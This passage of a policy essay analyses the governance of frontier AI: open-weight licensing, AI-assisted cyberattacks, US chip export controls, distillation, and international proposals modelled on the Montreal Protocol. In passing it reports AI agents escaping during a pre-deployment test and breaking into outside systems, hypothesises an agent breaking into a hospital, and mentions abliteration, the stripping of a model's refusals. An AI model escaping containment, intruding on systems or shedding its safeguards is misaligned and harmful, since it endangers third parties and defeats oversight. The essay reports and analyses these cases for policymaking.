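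K3's licence gives Moonshot some influence over the largest hosts because it lets Moonshot negotiate terms with them. For example, Moonshot could require them to filter dangerous requests, and the Commission could press Moonshot to do so. This would not work for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because its MIT licence lets anyone host the model without an agreement.

Control over hosts matters more for a very large model. At four bits per parameter, K3's weights need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Webster estimates that running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars of hardware. Most criminals would have to rent that hardware, and a cloud company can close their accounts. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which Huxiu says has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, would need only about 13.5 gigabytes at the same precision, so someone could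 run it on one good gaming graphics card without a host.

Because recalling released weights works so badly, the best time to act against a dangerous open-weight model is before its release. The EU's notification duty could give the Commission some warning, if the developer complies. China is much better placed to act then, because Moonshot's staff and offices are there, but China's published rules mainly protect people within the country.

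### Attackers and defenders of open models

Criminals already use open models in attacks across borders. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a 24 November 2026 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described attacks in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

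The most prominent of these tools is Artex. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Public reports don't establish whether the Commission's attackers ran it on an open model.

The British agency's account is good evidence that open models make attacks cheaper, but not that they enable new kinds of attack. The agency said none of the weaknesses were new and good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It didn't estimate how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access to closed ones. The models may also still lag in this field. Webster cites a US–British government assessment that rated recent top Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities.

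Cheaper attacks still matter, since a hospital with years of neglected security may have been safe mainly because nobody had time to attack it. AI agents search exhaustively and cost little to run, so attackers can try many such targets at once. A European regulator can't solve this by acting against Moonshot now, because attackers can keep using the model copies they already have.

Supporters of open release say that a business can adapt an existing model without paying to train one, and that a hospital can run it on its own servers without sending patients' records to another company. People's Daily Online adds that poorer countries get advanced AI at low cost, and cites Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, which developers in Singapore adapted for Southeast Asian languages. DeepSeek argues that openness lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves.

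American companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta made similar arguments in a July 2026 open letter, which asked the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. 张 counted 133 signatories within four days, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Many signatories sell chips or cloud services, so they gain when more people run open models. 张 also questions whether K3 is really available to everyone, since few can afford the hardware to run it.

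However, local control also benefits users, because nobody can recall a model they run themselves. When the US export directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June, European customers lost access overnight. Neither the US nor the Chinese government could have cut off a company running K3 on its own machines. For a small model with modest abilities, this independence probably outweighs the added risk. The balance changes for a model that can find serious software flaws as well as Mythos does, because users can do much more damage and nobody can recall it.

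### Controlling the chips

Governments can also restrict access to what developers need to train the next model. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 prevents companies from using such remote access to get around the limits on shipments.

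According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs an American licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. If they worked at 40% of their peak speed, they would need

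10^25 ÷ (750 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or a little over a year, to train a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The rule therefore leaves room for small projects but makes it hard to train a model like K3 on rented chips without a licence.

The rule counts the chips in linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a training run between them. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although buyers headquartered in the US are exempt. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

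The United States can exert this form of control without authority over Moonshot. It relies on its hold over chips, and a data centre in Malaysia that wants to keep buying them has a strong reason to comply. The EU has no comparable hold on a developer that doesn't need European customers.

Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The sources also say its competitor Z.AI has missed a November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that the rule could delay the release until 2027. But the rule had been in force only a week when these reports appeared, and one source attributes part of the existing delay to safeguards against distillation.

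Distillation weakens chip controls because the developer of the stronger model has already done much of the computing. A Chinese company that trains on an American model's answers therefore needs far fewer chips. The computing behind those answers doesn't count towards the new rule's threshold, because the American model runs in its owner's data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have used technical safeguards to make their models harder to distil. Nobody can do the same for a published model such as K3, because anyone who can run it can train another model on its answers unobserved.

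Better model designs also weaken the controls. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models three to four times as large. The controls also affect running a finished model less than training one. Huawei, for example, had its Ascend chips ready to run K3 on the day it was released.

The chip shortage may encourage open releases. Webster says Chinese developers struggle to serve their users while also training new models, and publishing the weights lets foreign hosts serve some of those users. The new rule could therefore delay Moonshot's next model while giving the company more reason to publish it. The rule doesn't affect existing copies of K3 or its successor K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had released by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

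## Proposals for common international rules

The United States can slow developers in China by restricting their access to chips, but most governments have no comparable power over foreign companies. To reduce the risk from a foreign developer, they need its home government to adopt similar rules. Governments and the United Nations made several proposals for common rules in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems during testing. None had become binding by early December.

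### Why some risks depend on the least careful country

Protection from a catastrophe that crosses borders is a global public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it helped provide the protection. This tempts each government to leave the work to others. How much that temptation matters depends on how the countries' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main cases in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), and Scott Barrett applied this kind of analysis to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

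In a weakest-link problem, the smallest effort determines the result. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so raising the others achieves nothing. One of Barrett's examples is smallpox, which could return to any country until every country had stopped its spread. In a best-shot problem, the largest effort determines the result. If one country can deflect an asteroid, the rest don't need to. For greenhouse gases, the result depends on the sum of everyone's cuts.

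AI involves all of these. Finding software flaws is close to a best-shot problem, since one company's discovery can lead to a fix that protects users in every country. Reducing AI-assisted fraud is more like a sum, because each country that catches some of the criminals reduces the total. Containing a model that could cause a catastrophe is mostly a weakest-link problem, because one escape or one publication of the weights may be enough.

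Suppose that three countries each host a developer with such a model. Two have strict rules, and the yearly chance of an escape is 1% in each. The third is lax, and its chance is 20%. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one escape in a year is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80) ≈ 21.6%.

| Change | Yearly chance of at least one escape |
| --- | --- |
| None | 21.6% |
| Both strict countries halve their own risk | 20.8% |
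| The lax country halves its risk | 11.8% |
| The lax country becomes as strict as the others | 3.0% |

The two strict countries can do little to reduce the risk of an escape by tightening their own rules further. The lax country could reduce it a lot by matching their rules, but may not want to. If an escape would cost each country $100 billion, this change would save each of the three an average of $18.6 billion a year. If the rules cost the lax country $25 billion a year, it would lose $6.4 billion a year overall by adopting them, even though the strict countries would gain $37.2 billion between them. They could get it to adopt the rules by each paying it $5 billion a year, or by threatening to withhold trade worth more than $6.4 billion a year to it.

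The figures are invented, and governments disagree about the real ones. A government that estimates its own developers' risk at 1% sees no benefit in stricter rules and will join only if others pay or pressure it.

### The instruments on offer

| Instrument | What it covers | Whom it binds | How anyone checks compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | Effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Countries that ratify it | Countries report to a conference of the parties |
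| Paris Call | Testing, incident sharing and shutdown mechanisms for frontier models | Nobody legally, though governments and companies have signed it | No procedure |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Testing before release, shared incident reports and a possible new institution | Nobody | The institution would "enable verification" |
| Canada's Technology Stability Board | AI safety and cybersecurity | Not settled | Not settled |
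| UN Secretary-General's call | A framework for managing AI risks | Nobody until countries agree on one | Independent oversight, which countries have yet to design |

Only the Framework Convention is a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. By March 2026 the EU and 18 countries, including Britain, Canada and Japan, had signed it, but none had ratified it, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026). It enters into force a little over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

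Even then, the convention would leave countries considerable discretion. Its principles apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can choose between applying the same obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". Most frontier developers are private companies, so the treaty's effect on them would depend largely on this choice. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that broke into a hospital during a test might therefore come under the convention more easily than under the AI Act. But the convention has no specific duties for frontier models, and a country would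 still need its own law to impose any on a developer.

The Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, is more specific about frontier models. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer lists the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The text also changed slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version doesn't.

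The developers promised to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. This goes further than the AI Act, which doesn't clearly cover either. But the promise covers only operations "within their control", so it leaves out copies that other people have downloaded. The developers also acknowledged the danger of abliteration (altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests) but didn't say what they would do about it.

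Other promises depend on national law. The signatories will comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", a promise that has little effect where those authorities have set none. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The most practical commitment is probably to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Regulators that can't test a model themselves could then at least compare other people's results.

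Finland and Norway had launched a broader appeal on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Four days later, the number of countries had reached 26, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026). The appeal asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That last task would be new. If a developer announced a model much better than any before it at finding software flaws, governments would have an agreed reason to meet before similar models spread.

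The appeal also calls on companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment. Governments would have to require this by law, because a company can change its own testing policy. Testing before deployment wouldn't have prevented the break-ins that the appeal mentions, since OpenAI's agents escaped during such a test. The safety protocols would therefore have to cover how securely companies run their tests.

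Canada wants a standing organisation called the Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had discussed such an organisation with other governments (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Canada doesn't appear to have published a charter for the board.

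The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. Its members agree on standards, put them into their own laws and review one another's progress, but the board can't impose rules. A similar board for AI could start without a treaty, which suits Solomon's timetable, but it would depend on its members wanting to follow the standards.

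At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies that build AI systems, as it does in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

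The UN already has two bodies that could help, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel, but neither can bind a government or a company. The Dialogue, which brings governments together with companies and researchers, first met in Geneva in July. On its opening day, the panel presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were failing to keep up with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue his one-year deadline.

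### Who wants common rules

The EU is the largest supporter of common rules. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the EU renewed its push for a global pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's midterm elections, in the hope that a weakened President Trump would be more willing to agree. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Her colleague Henna Virkkunen is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

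The elections may help less than EU officials hope. The president still conducts negotiations, and a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could pass a law similar to the EU's rules, but Trump could veto it.

The Trump administration objects to international regulation itself. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. A year later the US was still rejecting any push to regulate the technology, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Trump has also played down the risk, according to the headline of CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). The White House prefers its own Accord with six companies, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls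 for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still took part in the Paris meeting, although the US didn't sign the declaration, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. China's plans focus on the UN's role and poorer countries' access to AI, and include much less on letting outsiders inspect Chinese developers. China hasn't signed the Paris Call, and it hadn't joined the Finnish-Norwegian appeal by late September.

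Participants in the Barbados summit also emphasised access. They proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. This could give governments with no frontier developers a reason to join an agreement that would otherwise only restrict others. It would also need US cooperation, because the United States now requires licences to export advanced chips to several developing countries.

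Britain wasn't among the early signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, but it has moved closer to the supporters. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and India, none of which had signed the appeal.

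Critics say that voluntary texts lack force. The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Guterres similarly said in September that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is an earlier example of this weakness. Golpayegani and colleagues note that 193 countries adopted it, but it is not binding and is addressed to governments, so it created no legal duties for developers.

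However, a weak text can lead to a stronger one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. It gave governments a place to negotiate and share research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set limits. The Paris Call could play the same role as the convention for evaluation methods if its signatories build the repository they promised.

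Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026), published before the summer's break-ins, argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. The break-ins led to several declarations within a few months but no new international obligation, which fits the argument so far. Waiting for a worse incident is a poor plan for risks that could kill many people the first time they happen, so the steps that don't need a treaty deserve more attention than they get.

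### Sharing information under Article 78(5)

The AI Act already gives the EU a way to warn other countries. Under Article 78(5), the Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements with them. The exchange must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements.

Suppose that Norvane, the hypothetical developer, reports to the AI Office that one of its agents broke into a hospital in Lyon through an unknown flaw in the hospital's software. A hospital in Osaka uses the same software. If Japan's regulator had an arrangement with the EU for sharing confidential information, the AI Office could pass on the details at once. Without one, it could share only non-confidential information, which would almost certainly exclude the details of an unrepaired flaw. Arnold and Llerena argue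 that the United States should want an arrangement too, because the AI Office will receive information that could help protect American networks. They expect the arrangement to place little burden on regulators once it exists.

The word "regulatory" could exclude the bodies that are probably best able to use such a warning, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, because they test models and don't regulate anyone. The Commission could interpret the word broadly, or the arrangement could name a ministry that passes the information on. A company may also report less candidly if it expects a foreign government to read the report, especially if that government's intelligence services might exploit the flaw before anyone repairs it. An arrangement should therefore limit what the recipient may do with the information.

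Sharing helps other countries prepare for a danger, but in the earlier example it wouldn't make the lax country any stricter.

### Recognising each other's tests

Under a mutual recognition agreement, a country accepts tests that an approved body has carried out in another. The EU has such agreements for ordinary products with countries including the United States and Japan. Article 39 of the AI Act allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk systems in the same way as European ones if their country has an agreement with the EU. The Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models, although the Commission could take foreign test results into account when judging whether a provider complies.

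Recognising model tests done abroad would help countries that have few evaluators of their own. The Paris Call suggests using an existing group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to make test results easier to compare.

If mutual recognition required every member to accept the others' approvals, developers would go to the most lenient tester, and its standards would in effect apply everywhere. Christoph proposes a standard summary of test results, which would avoid this problem because each regulator would still make its own decision. For example, if a British team reported that a model completed 14 of 20 simulated network attacks, the EU and Japan could require different safeguards. Members could also repeat a few of each other's tests to discourage careless work.

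### Trade measures and the Montreal Protocol

Neither of these steps puts much pressure on a country that prefers to stay out. The best precedent for applying such pressure is the Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members agreed to phase the chemicals out and ban trade in them with countries that hadn't joined. A country outside the agreement lost suppliers and export markets, and it lost more with each new member. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. Every UN member has since ratified the protocol. The trade ban and the fund match the two ways of persuading the lax country in the earlier example.

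A similar agreement for AI could allow sales of advanced chips and cloud computing only to countries that apply agreed safety rules to their developers. The American chip rule of November 2026 instead restricts companies based on where they are headquartered. A Chinese developer can't regain access by accepting inspections or improving its security, so the rule gives it no reason to do either. To attract new members, an agreement would have to let them buy the chips once they complied, which American officials who see China as a military rival would find hard to accept.

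AI also differs from CFCs in ways that make an agreement harder:

- A CFC is a known molecule that officials can identify and weigh. Nobody has an equally reliable measure of how dangerous a model is, and training compute is only a rough substitute.
- Customs officers can stop a tank of refrigerant at the border, but a copy of a model's weights can cross it over the internet. Controls would have to concentrate on chips.
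- Chemical companies could develop substitutes and sell those instead. A company or an army that gives up a more capable model has no obvious substitute for the advantage it loses.
- Damage to the ozone layer depends on the sum of emissions, so a little smuggling does little harm. One secret training run could be enough for a catastrophe, which means that inspectors would have to find nearly every violation.

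The last and most serious difference is that an AI agreement would need much stricter verification than the Montreal Protocol did, because AI training is much easier to hide than the production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could look for, but better algorithms and distillation keep reducing the amount needed for a given level of capability.

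The protocol's procedure for tightening limits would still be worth copying. A two-thirds majority of its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already controls, and the change binds all members without new ratification. An AI agreement could update a compute threshold the same way.

The protocol also took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. This reassured the early members that they wouldn't bear the costs alone. An AI agreement could similarly take effect only after ratification by countries that host two-thirds of the world's advanced AI chips. But so many of those chips are in the United States that the agreement almost certainly couldn't take effect without US ratification.
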